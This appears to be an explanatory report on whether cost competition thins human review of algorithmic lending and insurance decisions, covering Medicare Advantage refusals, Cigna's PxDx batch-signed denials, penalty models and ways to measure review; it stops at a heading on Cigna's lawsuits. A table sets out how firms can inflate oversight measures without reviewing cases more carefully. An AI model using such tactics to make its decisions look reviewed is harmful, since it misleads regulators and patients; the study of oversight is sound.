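# Whether Competition Thins Out Human Review of AI Decisions in Lending and Insurance, and Whether Regulators Can Prevent It

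## How lenders and insurers decide, and where people review the software

In lending and insurance, human review means that a person who can change the outcome examines an individual case, before or after software assesses it. Banks and insurers have long employed loan officers, nurses and claims adjusters to assess cases. They have moved much of this work to software, first to simple scoring rules and later to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases. People still review cases at some points, because the firm wants them to or because the law requires it.

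Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms. An adverse decision is a refusal, a reduction or a worse price, so an insurer that cuts a nursing-home stay from thirty days to fourteen has made an adverse decision, even though it approved part of the stay.

### A personal loan

Suppose a woman applies online to borrow $8,000 to pay off her credit cards. The lender obtains her credit report, and software rejects applications that don't meet the lender's fixed requirements, such as a minimum credit score. A model then estimates how likely she is to default, and the lender uses that estimate to set a rate or refuse the loan. Other programs check her identity and income. A person may step in at this stage, for instance if a payslip and a bank record don't match, but usually to resolve the mismatch rather than to reconsider whether to make the loan.

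Some lenders need little human involvement. Upstart is a US company whose models underwrite loans for banks, credit unions and investors, and 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 required no human involvement by the company. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, defines this measure as covering every step from the first rate request to final funding. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it covers only the steps up to approval, partly because some local rules require a person to act before the loan is funded.

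The 91% figure is a share of loans made, so it leaves out everyone who applied and didn't get a loan. In the same half-year, Upstart turned 19.2% of rate inquiries into loans. The rest include eligible people who didn't take the offer and people who were refused, and the 91% doesn't show how many of the refusals a person reviewed.

A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *What can I do if my credit application was denied* explains that the lender must also give a refused applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it, and if a credit score played a part, she is entitled to the number. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve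 Compliance Violations in 2022* lists these among the required disclosures. The disclosures may help her correct her file or apply elsewhere, but they don't require a person at the lender to review her application again.

### Nursing-home care under Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, comes in two versions. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly at set rates and mostly checks the bills afterwards. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for that member's care. The insurer must cover everything traditional Medicare covers except hospice. But the government does not pay the insurer more when a member spends more days in a nursing home, so the insurer saves money on each day it refuses to cover.

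These plans now cover more than half of the people in Medicare. By 2023 they had more than 30 million members, and UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana enrolled 58% of them, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that draws on the three companies' internal documents. Almost all members belong to a plan that uses prior authorization, meaning that the insurer won't pay for certain treatments unless it approves them in advance. Traditional Medicare uses it only in specified cases.

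When an 80-year-old man is in hospital with a broken hip, his doctor may want him to go next to a skilled nursing facility, which offers short-term nursing and physical therapy. Care after a hospital stay is called post-acute care. It also includes inpatient rehabilitation facilities, for patients who need intense therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, for people who remain critically ill for a long time. Hospital staff submit the request through an online portal or, in some cases, by fax.

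The insurer's software may sort the request, compare the medical record with the coverage criteria and approve it immediately. It may also recommend where the patient should go next, as the nH Predict algorithm did at naviHealth, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare. If the software does not approve the request, a nurse or doctor looks at it.

An insurer that expects to refuse on medical grounds must also have a physician or another licensed health professional with sufficient expertise review the decision before issuing it, under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*. A companion rule, which the AAMC (the association of US medical colleges) quotes, requires the insurer to base the decision on the patient's medical history, his doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, among other things. Employees with no clinical training can issue refusals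 on administrative grounds, which depend on the terms of the plan.

Even after approving care, an insurer may review it again while the patient is receiving it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health-policy nonprofit KFF, lists this step alongside prior authorization and the review of bills afterwards. The man with the broken hip could be approved for two weeks and then face a new decision about the third.

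He can challenge a refusal at five levels. The insurer reconsiders first. If it refuses again or misses its deadline, the case passes automatically to an independent contractor that has its own doctors and works for the federal Medicare agency. He can then appeal to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal judge.

Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million prior authorization requests in 2022 and refused about 3.4 million of them (7.4%) in whole or in part. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that patients sought reconsideration, the first step in an appeal, for fewer than one in ten of those refusals. The appeal figures do not show whether the other patients paid for the care themselves, went without it, or made some other arrangement.

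### A motor or property claim

Car and home insurers decide claims after the damage has happened. Suppose someone backs into a parked car, and its owner reports the damage and uploads photographs through the insurer's app. Software can confirm that the policy was in force, estimate the repair cost from the photographs, score the claim for signs of fraud and sort it into a queue. If the claim is small and nothing about it looks unusual, the insurer may pay it without human review. A large claim, or one with a high fraud score, goes to an adjuster, who investigates the loss and works out what the insurer owes. For storm or fire damage, the adjuster may visit the house.

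The adverse decision here is often a low payment rather than a refusal, and the owner may not realize the payment is too low until the garage sends its bill. The owner can then send the insurer a second estimate, complain to the state insurance regulator or sue. Many property policies also provide for appraisal, in which each side names an appraiser and an umpire settles whatever the two appraisers cannot agree on.

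US guidance on insurers' use of AI covers these claims as well as health claims. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin that applies to every type of state-regulated insurance and to claims payment, fraud detection and pricing. The bulletin directs insurers to ensure that decisions AI makes or supports comply with existing insurance law, and to put controls on the AI systems. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026, according to KFF.

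### Every case, exceptions or samples

Firms can have people review software decisions in quite different ways, all of which tend to be called "human in the loop". Under case-by-case approval, no decision takes effect until a person signs it, so a firm with 10,000 cases a month, for example, would need 10,000 reviews. Under exception handling, software settles the ordinary cases and passes on perhaps 900 that a rule flags, for instance because a document is unreadable, the sum is large or the score is close to the cut-off. Under sample auditing, software settles every case and staff check perhaps 200 afterwards.

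Exception handling is only as good as the rule that picks the exceptions. If the software has the wrong income for an applicant and produces a clear refusal from it, the rule doesn't flag the case and nobody reviews it. An audit may catch the mistake, and audits are good at finding faults that affect hundreds of files, but by then the applicant has received her decision. An audit counts as human review here only if the auditor can reopen the case. Case-by-case approval may be the most protective arrangement, but reviewers can sign every file while reading very little.

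Most firms mix the three. Upstart's 91% figure describes exception handling for the loans it makes. Medicare Advantage insurers say they use exception handling for approvals and require a physician to decide each medical refusal.

### Four ways to thin review

A firm can keep all its reviewers and still have less review than it used to. Thinning of review covers any of four reductions, with an invented example of each:

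- Fewer cases: a lender that sent every application above $5,000 to a loan officer raises the threshold to $25,000.
- Less time per case: an adjuster who had 20 files a day now has 60.
- Lower qualification: an insurer moves requests for stroke rehabilitation from specialist physicians to general nurses.
- Less freedom to disagree: a reviewer may still overrule the software, but now needs a manager's signature each time.

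Reducing human review isn't always harmful. If the software is right more often than the loan officer, the lender in the first example may be treating its applicants better. Whether the software is more accurate has to be tested case by case, and the answer could differ between decisions about a $5,000 loan and decisions about a nursing-home bed.

Firms can also substitute one of the four reductions for another, which matters for anyone drafting a law. The Medicare Advantage regulation specifies which refusals a professional must review and what expertise that professional needs, but its review requirement sets no minimum time. An insurer under pressure to save money could therefore keep the same number of reviews and the same job titles but spend less time on each review. The fourth reduction is probably the hardest to detect from outside, since caseloads and credentials can stay the same.

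### Why approvals come first and refusals cause the disputes

KFF notes that health insurers have used decision trees to generate approvals for some time. Insurers had clear reasons to start with approvals: nobody appeals them, fast ones please both patients and hospitals, and the insurer can estimate in advance what a wrong one will cost. The US surgeon general has suggested that such tools, properly applied, could ease clinician burnout by reducing prior authorization paperwork. Automating refusals also saves less where the law requires a professional to review each medical refusal. In 2023 letters to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana all said that their automation may only approve, and that a physician must make any final refusal on medical grounds.

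The pattern is weaker in lending. Lenders use minimum credit scores to refuse people as readily as to accept them, and the US notice rules described above require lenders to give reasons but not to have a person review the decision. Lenders also find out about mistaken approvals when borrowers default, but an applicant they wrongly refused leaves no repayment record to learn from.

Even software that can only approve requests has some effect on refusals. Once it has cleared the easy ones, the reviewer sees only requests it did not approve, and she knows this. The subcommittee's staff warn that nurses and doctors in this position may face pressure to rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Their warning is a reason to look for such pressure, but it does not establish how common the pressure is.

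Refusals are the contested decisions because the customer bears the consequences, often quickly. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found, for example, that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana at more than sixteen times its overall rate. High refusal rates do not by themselves show that the refusals were wrong or that software produced them. But they help explain the widespread discontent over prior authorization described by KFF Health News, which also notes press investigations of algorithms that deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review.

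Patients have brought class actions over the use of particular algorithms in denials, and those cases were still in progress in May 2026. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing them individually. The settlement set up a fund for the people affected. KFF points out that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. Older, simpler automation can also leave out human review. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical refusals, and some states now require it by law.

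### Competition and the legal minimum

Firms pay people to review decisions, so a firm that spends less on review can charge lower prices or keep more profit. Its rivals must then cut review too or bear the higher cost. It is plausible that competition on cost thins review in this way, but other causes would have much the same effects. An insurer that receives a fixed payment per member gains by refusing coverage even if it has no competitors, and a lender may cut review because its model now outperforms its loan officers. So one question is whether competition on cost reduces review beyond what these other causes would do anyway.

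The other question is whether a regulator can enforce a minimum level of human review. A minimum review rule legally requires a specified kind of person to review certain decisions to a specified standard, and every firm it covers has a reason to comply as cheaply as it can. The answer to the first question affects the second. If competition is the main cause, a rule that binds all firms equally also protects careful firms from being undercut. If the fixed payment is the main cause, each insurer would still gain by complying in name only, whatever its rivals did, so the regulator would have to check the reviews themselves.

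## Calculating when a firm gains by cutting review

Any firm that cuts review saves reviewers' time. Its other gains and losses depend on who bears the losses from the mistakes reviewers would have caught, so two firms can have quite different reasons for cutting the same kind of review. An insurer that wrongly refuses to cover a nursing-home stay keeps the money the stay would have cost, while a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses the interest she would have paid.

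### The gain on one proposed refusal

Suppose an insurer's software proposes to refuse a request for care, and a reviewer normally examines the proposal before it takes effect. If the insurer stops these reviews, its average gain per proposed refusal is:

G = c + w·d·(1 − a·v)·S − w·d·f

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of one review | $60 |
| w | Share of proposed refusals that are wrong | 15% |
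| d | Share of those wrong refusals that a reviewer catches | 80% |
| a | Appeal rate | 18% |
| v | Overturn rate | 95% |
| S | Payment the insurer avoids when a refusal stands | $12,743 |
| f | Expected penalty per wrongful refusal | Unknown |

The values of c, w and d are invented. The appeal and overturn rates are for nursing-home refusals at 19 insurers in June 2024, and come from PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). S is the difference between traditional Medicare's 2022 averages for a nursing-home stay ($14,650) and 30 days of home health visits ($1,907), both reported by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This assumes that a refused patient gets the home visits instead.

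In an example with 100 proposed refusals, 15 are wrong and a reviewer would catch 12 of them. Without review, those 12 patients are wrongly refused. About two of them appeal and win, so the insurer pays for their care. It avoids paying $12,743 for each of the other ten or so, about $126,800 in total, and saves $6,000 in reviewers' time. Before any penalty, the insurer gains about $1,328 per proposed refusal, more than 95% of it from unpaid care.

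The gain disappears when f reaches about $11,060 per wrongful refusal. This break-even penalty equals c/(w·d) + (1 − a·v)·S, or $500 for the reviewers' time plus $10,564 for the unpaid care. Because f is an average over all wrongful refusals, including undetected ones, a regulator that penalized one in ten would have to charge about $110,600 for each.

A Medicare Advantage insurer can't lawfully abolish these reviews, since a health professional must review every refusal on medical grounds. But it could get most of the gain if its reviewers signed without reading. It would save nothing on labor, because it would still pay them $60 a case, but it would gain about $1,268 from care it didn't pay for.

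### Comparing the example with insurers' own figures

Documents from CVS suggest that the proportions in the example are roughly right. In October 2022 the company estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It put the medical savings from 225,000 refusals of the same type at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. By these estimates, a refusal was worth well over a hundred times as much to CVS as an avoided review. The figures cover all of CVS's insurance business and all kinds of inpatient admission. They also include savings from correct refusals, which an insurer is entitled to make, so they don't show that CVS profited from mistakes.

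S is less certain for a particular insurer, because Medicare Advantage plans negotiate their own prices with nursing homes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives a newer average of $16,000 per stay in traditional Medicare in 2023. Using that average with the same home-care figure raises the gain to about $1,460.

The weakest figures are probably the error share and the catch rate. In the example, reviewers leave three wrongful refusals among the 88 that go out, or about 3%. The health department's inspector general found that 13% of a sample of refusals from 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. For the example to match that rate, reviewers would have to catch only about 15% of the software's mistakes, or the software would have to be wrong in about 43% of the refusals it proposed. The comparison is loose, since the 2019 sample wasn't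 limited to refusals that software had proposed, but it suggests that an 80% catch rate is generous. With a 15% catch rate, dropping review would gain the insurer only about $300 a case, because reviewers who catch few mistakes add little to what it pays for care.

The gain also depends heavily on the appeal rate. If every wrongly refused patient appealed, with the same 95% success rate, the gain would fall from $1,328 to about $136. An insurer that could predict who would appeal could therefore review those cases carefully and neglect the rest. In late 2022 and early 2023, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag likely appeals in post-acute care. The group's emails also describe a benign purpose, which was to collect better clinical information early and reach the correct decision. The Senate staff worried that the company might aim this effort at likely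 appeals rather than at wrongful refusals generally. CVS planned a model to forecast the volume of appeals but didn't put it into use.

CVS made a similar calculation for approvals. In 2019 it tested a model that would approve some inpatient requests without review. One setting approved a case only if the saving in staff time exceeded the expected cost of paying for care that CVS's reviewers would have refused. For Medicare Advantage members, that setting produced a net saving of about $3.6 million. A looser setting raised the rate of "mistake" approvals from 1.5% to 2.1% and turned the saving into a loss of more than $400,000. CVS didn't use the model to decide admissions between 2019 and 2022, but it introduced a version for nursing homes in May 2023.

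The test shows why an insurer may want people to check possible approvals of expensive care closely. The insurer pays for every mistaken approval, but it pays for a mistaken refusal only if the patient appeals or a regulator intervenes.

### What the formula leaves out

Federal law requires Medicare Advantage insurers to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and on improving its quality, and to repay any shortfall to the government. An insurer already at that minimum would have to repay each dollar it saved by refusing care, so its gain would shrink to the $60 in reviewers' time. An insurer well above the minimum keeps the whole saving. Spending on extra benefits such as dental care also counts toward the 85%, so an insurer at the minimum could refuse some nursing-home stays and spend the money on dental benefits to attract members from its rivals.

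A refusal can also cost the insurer money later, because a patient who goes home too early may fall again and need another hospital stay. The Senate report cites research suggesting that proper post-acute care makes a return to hospital less likely, but also studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less of this care and did as well as other patients, or better. The formula would need a separate deduction for these later costs, as well as for handling appeals and defending lawsuits.

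Reviewers sometimes mistakenly approve care that the software was right to refuse, so dropping review also saves the insurer the cost of that care. The formula leaves out this saving, which involves no wrong to the patient. It also leaves out the harm that a wrongful refusal does to the patient's health, so the break-even penalty removes the insurer's gain but doesn't reflect that harm.

The formula also covers partial cuts if c is the amount saved and d is the drop in the catch rate. Suppose an insurer halves the review time per case, which saves $30 and lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50%. The insurer gains about $505 on each proposed refusal, even though its reviewers still look at every case.

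The catch rate can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) starts from the fact that when cases need more time in total than reviewers have, some go unread or all get less attention. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The model doesn't use estimates from real institutions, and Naito designed it for fields where anyone can submit work. Insurers have more control than patent offices because they choose which services need advance approval and can staff accordingly. If their reviewers are overloaded year after year, that is at least partly the insurer's choice.

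### Why a lender may drop review without any rival

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender's software refuses 100 applicants, five of whom would have repaid. A reviewer finds half of those five, and each good loan earns the lender $400. Reviewing all 100 files brings in $1,000, or $10 per applicant, and costs $6,000, or $60 per applicant. The lender therefore gains $50 per applicant by dropping review.

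The same formula covers this case if S is minus $400, because the lender gives up money when it wrongly refuses someone. Both the lender and the applicant would gain from correcting the mistake, but the lender's gain is too small to cover the cost of searching for it. A lender with no competitors would make the same choice, so a decline in loan review isn't by itself evidence of competitive pressure.

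Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. With a catch rate of one half and earnings of $400 per good loan, review pays for itself once 30% of the refused applicants would have repaid. That share is unlikely across all refusals but quite possible among people just below the cut-off, so a purely self-interested lender might still send close cases to a loan officer. Review would also pay for itself if each good loan earned more than $2,400, so lenders may keep human review longer for larger loans than for small personal loans.

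To make this lender review every refusal, a regulator would need an expected penalty of about $2,000 for each good applicant the lender wrongly refused. That is much less than the $11,060 in the insurance example, but regulators may find it harder to apply because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In the insurance example, an auditor can at least compare a refused nursing-home stay with the patient's medical record and the coverage rules.

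### Adding a competitor

Competition changes the calculation when a firm can use its savings from cutting review to take customers from a firm that keeps it. Suppose two insurers, A and B, each decide whether to keep review or cut it. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, and these figures are again invented.

| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 6, B: 14 |
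| A cuts review | A: 14, B: 6 | A: 8, B: 8 |

If only A cuts review, it lowers its premiums, wins customers from B and earns 14. If both cut review, neither wins customers from the other, the lower premiums pass the savings on to buyers, and both face more complaints and lawsuits. Each then earns 8, down from 10.

If B keeps review, A earns 14 by cutting it and 10 by keeping it. If B cuts review, A earns 8 by cutting and 6 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting in either case, and the same holds for B. So both cut, and each earns 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if both kept review. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that wants to keep review can't solve the problem alone, because it earns only 6 if its rival cuts.

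If a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 5 on any firm that cuts review, a firm that cuts alone earns 9 instead of 14, which is less than the 10 it would earn by keeping review. If both cut, each earns 3, which is less than the 6 a firm earns by keeping review while its rival cuts. Any expected penalty above 4 therefore makes keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does.

A penalty between 2 and 4 will probably lead one firm to cut review while the other keeps it, so a weak penalty could leave the careful firm undercut. At 3, for example, a firm gains by cutting if its rival keeps review (11 against 10), but does better to keep review if its rival cuts (6 against 5). As with f, these are expected penalties. If the regulator detects one cut in four, the fine itself has to exceed 16 for the expected penalty to exceed 4.

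*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of firms that replace workers with AI. Competing firms automate more than is best for them as a group, even though each can see the damage. In the model, that damage comes from lost wages and lower consumer spending. The model leaves out competition on price and quality, so it supports the general logic of the table but provides little evidence about lenders or insurers in particular.

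The table describes a market only if one firm gains by cutting review but both lose when both cut it. The second condition fails where insurers receive a fixed payment per member and most refused patients don't appeal. If both insurers cut review, each might earn 12 rather than 8. They would then cut it even if they could make a binding agreement not to, and would have little reason to welcome a rule requiring both to keep it. The lending example doesn't fit the table for a different reason, since both lenders save $50 a case and borrowers may benefit if the savings lower interest rates.

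The table also misleads where customers can see the quality of review and choose accordingly. Someone buying health insurance can hardly judge how a plan will handle a claim for a hip fracture years later. Hospitals can judge better because they deal with several insurers every day. In a March 2024 survey cited in the Senate report, 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023. Prior authorization was only one source of friction, along with slow payment. But losing hospitals makes a plan harder to sell, which reduces what an insurer gains by cutting review when its rivals don't.

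Rivals may also hold back if each can see what the other does. A firm that cuts review gains 4 in the first year. If its rival follows a year later, both earn 2 less in every later year than they did before either cut, and by the fourth year the first firm has lost more than it gained. But this restraint depends on the rival noticing the cut, and a fall in the minutes spent on each file is much harder for rivals to see than a fall in premiums.

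### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Each review may cost more as software improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their argument that when errors are rare, people must work hard to check results that are nearly always right, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

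Suppose careful reading takes effort that a reviewer values at $2 per case, and the firm can see only whether the final decision was right. If the software errs in one case in ten, careful reading changes the outcome in one case in ten, so the firm must offer $20 for each correct decision to make the effort worthwhile. If the software errs in one case in a hundred, the firm must offer $200, and it pays that on almost every case because almost every decision is correct. According to Wharton's summary, firms may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that a firm that wants effort from a person may invest less in making its AI reliable.

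*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and p is the software's error rate, pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Under more elaborate contracts that still depend only on accuracy, pay must also rise as errors become rarer, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only threefold. More elaborate contracts might therefore require much smaller pay increases.

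They also propose planting errors as a solution. The firm deliberately makes the software's answer wrong in some of the reviewer's cases and pays her a bonus for each one she catches. With planted errors in one case in twenty and a $40 bonus, careful reading earns her $2 a case on average, however rarely the software fails on its own. The method works only if she can't tell planted cases from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past errors that people have corrected, which an insurer already has in the refusals it reversed on appeal. The insurer would have to keep the planted refusals from reaching patients.

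The paradox depends on assumptions that don't always hold. It assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A firm that can dismiss a reviewer for missing an error has a cheaper way to motivate checking, although the threat of dismissal also weakens as errors become rare. Yin and colleagues also assume that the reviewer knows how often the software is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge the AI's ability, and a reviewer who overrates the software may check too little even when the pay is set correctly. Professional pride could make reviewers check more, though according to Wharton's summary it is probably not enough when the AI rarely fails.

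Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins) describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than recruiters with worse AI. The decline in effort may not be gradual. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), reviewers who differ only slightly in their ability to check AI output can behave very differently.

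In insurance, the most important assumption is that the firm wants its reviewers to find errors. But in the claims example, each wrongful refusal a reviewer catches costs the insurer about $10,600 on average, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay reviewers to stay alert. The paradox applies better to mistaken approvals, which the insurer wants to catch, and to lending. In lending, more accurate software leaves fewer good applicants among the refusals and makes it more expensive to keep someone looking for them.

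Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker whose skill grows when the AI fails and she has to work out the answer, and fades when she relies on the AI. As the AI becomes more reliable, people must handle a growing share of cases without its help to keep their skill constant. For radiology, that share is above nine in ten in the model. The result weakens if people also learn from checking correct answers, and vanishes only if checking teaches them as much as diagnosing a failure. A firm that cuts review for a few years may therefore find it expensive to restore.

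### How much output still needs a person

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. For each task, they compare the cost of using AI with a human wage, and the cost of checking the result with a "verification budget", the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. Checking costs more when experts' wages are high, when the truth takes a long time to emerge, or when the checkers lack experience. If AI costs less than the wage but checking costs more than the budget, the task falls into what they call the runaway risk zone. A firm then gains by using AI unchecked, because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm.

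The lending example fits this description. Review costs $60 and is worth $10 to the lender, and no one learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The claims example fits less well. A $60 review restores an average of about $1,530 in care to patients, so it is affordable by any ordinary standard, but the insurer drops it because the benefit goes to the patients. Catalini and colleagues define the budget both as willingness to pay for safety and as the economic value of the task, and in claims these can be very different amounts.

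They also take the wage and the budget as given in their core model. The paper asserts that competitive pressure pushes firms toward unchecked AI, but competition can't reduce the budget in a model that holds it fixed. Their result on liability is more useful to a regulator, though it is close to true by definition. Making firms pay for harm raises the budget, and a higher budget can only increase the number of tasks worth checking. The expected penalty f has the same effect in the claims formula.

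*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much AI output a person would still have to inspect to keep errors to 1% of the final output. It tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. A person had to inspect all of the output when the models only did the task, 49% when they also cited their sources and stated their confidence, and 44% when each model then re-read and corrected its own work.

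The 100% figure results largely from the method, since Ahuja lets the reviewer choose cases only by the model's stated confidence. An insurer could instead choose by claim size or treatment type. The lower shares kept errors within the limit in only 17 of 20 tests with stated confidence and 16 of 20 with re-reading. On summaries of real filings, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, and none of the tasks was a claim or credit decision. The exact shares are therefore a poor guide to an insurer's or lender's workload.

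A cheaper alternative is to let AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues assume that this fails badly because both systems share blind spots, but they don't measure how badly. In Ahuja's tests, re-reading left average accuracy unchanged at 94.8% and took nearly twice as long. But each model was checking its own work, where shared blind spots are most likely, so a different model might do better.

Even a large reduction in checking might not make review profitable in the lending example. If the lender could review only 49% of refused applicants and still find as many wrongly refused ones, the cost would fall from $60 to about $29 per refused applicant, still well above the $10 return. To break even, it would have to find the same number by reviewing only about a sixth of the files. The same selection would also halve the insurer's review costs, but the insurer would still gain $1,268 from unpaid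 care.

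## Measuring how much review takes place

In November 2026, UnitedHealth published an audit of how its insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, writes the clinical criteria it uses to approve or refuse care. The audit found few faults. But Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit didn't examine how the company applies those criteria to the more than 48 million people in its plans. An insurer can have excellent criteria and still have reviewers who never open a file, so an examiner or a court needs measures of the reviewing itself.

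Most firms could produce the six measures below from their own records, but a firm can improve all six without reviewing any case more carefully.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads | How a firm can make it look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How much attention a file could have received | Some cases are simple, and an average can hide many instant decisions | Leave files open on screen, or count the minutes of clerks who prepared them |
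| Cases per reviewer | The most time a reviewer could have spent on each case | Caseloads differ in difficulty, and reviewers may have other duties | Add managers and part-time staff to the headcount |
| Whether the reviewer opened the file | Whether she could have seen more than the software's summary | She may open a file without reading it | Have the system open every file automatically |
| Share of software outputs changed | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | Accurate software and passive reviewers both produce a low share | Count trivial corrections as changes |
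| Appeal rate | How many people challenge adverse decisions | People may give up because they are ill, the sum is small or the letter is unclear | Make appeals slower or harder to file |
| Overturn rate | How often a second look changes the result | People who appeal aren't typical, and they may send new documents | Settle the strongest complaints before they become formal appeals |

### How Cigna's PxDx system refused claims

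The best-known dispute about review time concerns the PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, described the system in March 2023 in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses it accepted as reasons for each. When a doctor submitted a claim for treatment, Cigna's system checked the procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they matched, the system could approve payment automatically. If they didn't, it marked the claim for refusal as medically unnecessary and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said medical directors signed these refusals in batches without looking at patient records. One former Cigna doctor said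 it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The system changed which claims were worth refusing. In the ordinary process, a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them. In 2014, when it was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review, Cigna considered adding the test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, so refusing these claims through the ordinary process would probably have cost more than it saved.

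Before Cigna added the nerve test to PxDx, it paid claims for the test without review. An examiner who counted only the claims that went to a doctor would have thought Cigna was increasing human review when it added the test, even though thousands of patients a year lost coverage they had previously received.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

According to documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is two months' full-time work for about 78 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

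Review times can vary widely around an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. A doctor who signed 99 claims at a fifth of a second each, the pace of 50 in ten seconds, and spent 100 seconds on one more would also average 1.2 seconds. An examiner should therefore ask for the time on each claim, or at least the median, and for the number of claims signed in each batch.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but caseloads put an upper limit on review time without relying on it. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day, she could have spent at most nine or ten seconds on each claim, on average. At 1.2 seconds each, the claims would have taken her about 40 hours in total, or an hour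 a day. Her caseload doesn't show which figure is closer to the actual average, but it rules out an average of several minutes per claim.

This check works only if the scorecard figures count refusals that she personally signed. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total refusals, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. Two other medical directors had totals of more than 80,000 and 63,000 over two months of early 2022. A company-wide average of cases per reviewer would have hidden this concentration, because it would have included doctors who handled few or no PxDx claims.

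### Opened files and changed outputs

A computer log can usually show whether a reviewer opened a file, which is simpler to determine than how long she spent on it. According to ProPublica, the PxDx doctors never had to open one. But the log needs careful reading, because for a routine blood test the insurer may have received only a claim form, and the reviewer may have no medical record to open unless she asks for one. The number of times she asked for records would then be a better sign of real review than the number of files she opened.

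The share of software outputs that reviewers change is harder to interpret. Suppose one insurer's software is wrong in 2% of the refusals it proposes, and its reviewers catch every mistake. A second insurer's software is wrong in 20%, and its reviewers catch one mistake in ten. Reviewers at both insurers change 2% of the proposed refusals, but the first insurer sends out no wrongful refusals, while the second sends out 18 for every 100 refusals its software proposes. Distinguishing between the two requires a separate measure of the software's errors.

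It is more revealing if reviewers change none of tens of thousands of decisions, because even good software makes some mistakes at that volume. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims PxDx paid and how many it sent to doctors for refusal, and the scorecards ProPublica describes counted refusals. An examiner would need to know how many claims the doctors decided to pay after PxDx had marked them for refusal.

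### Cigna's defense and the two lawsuits

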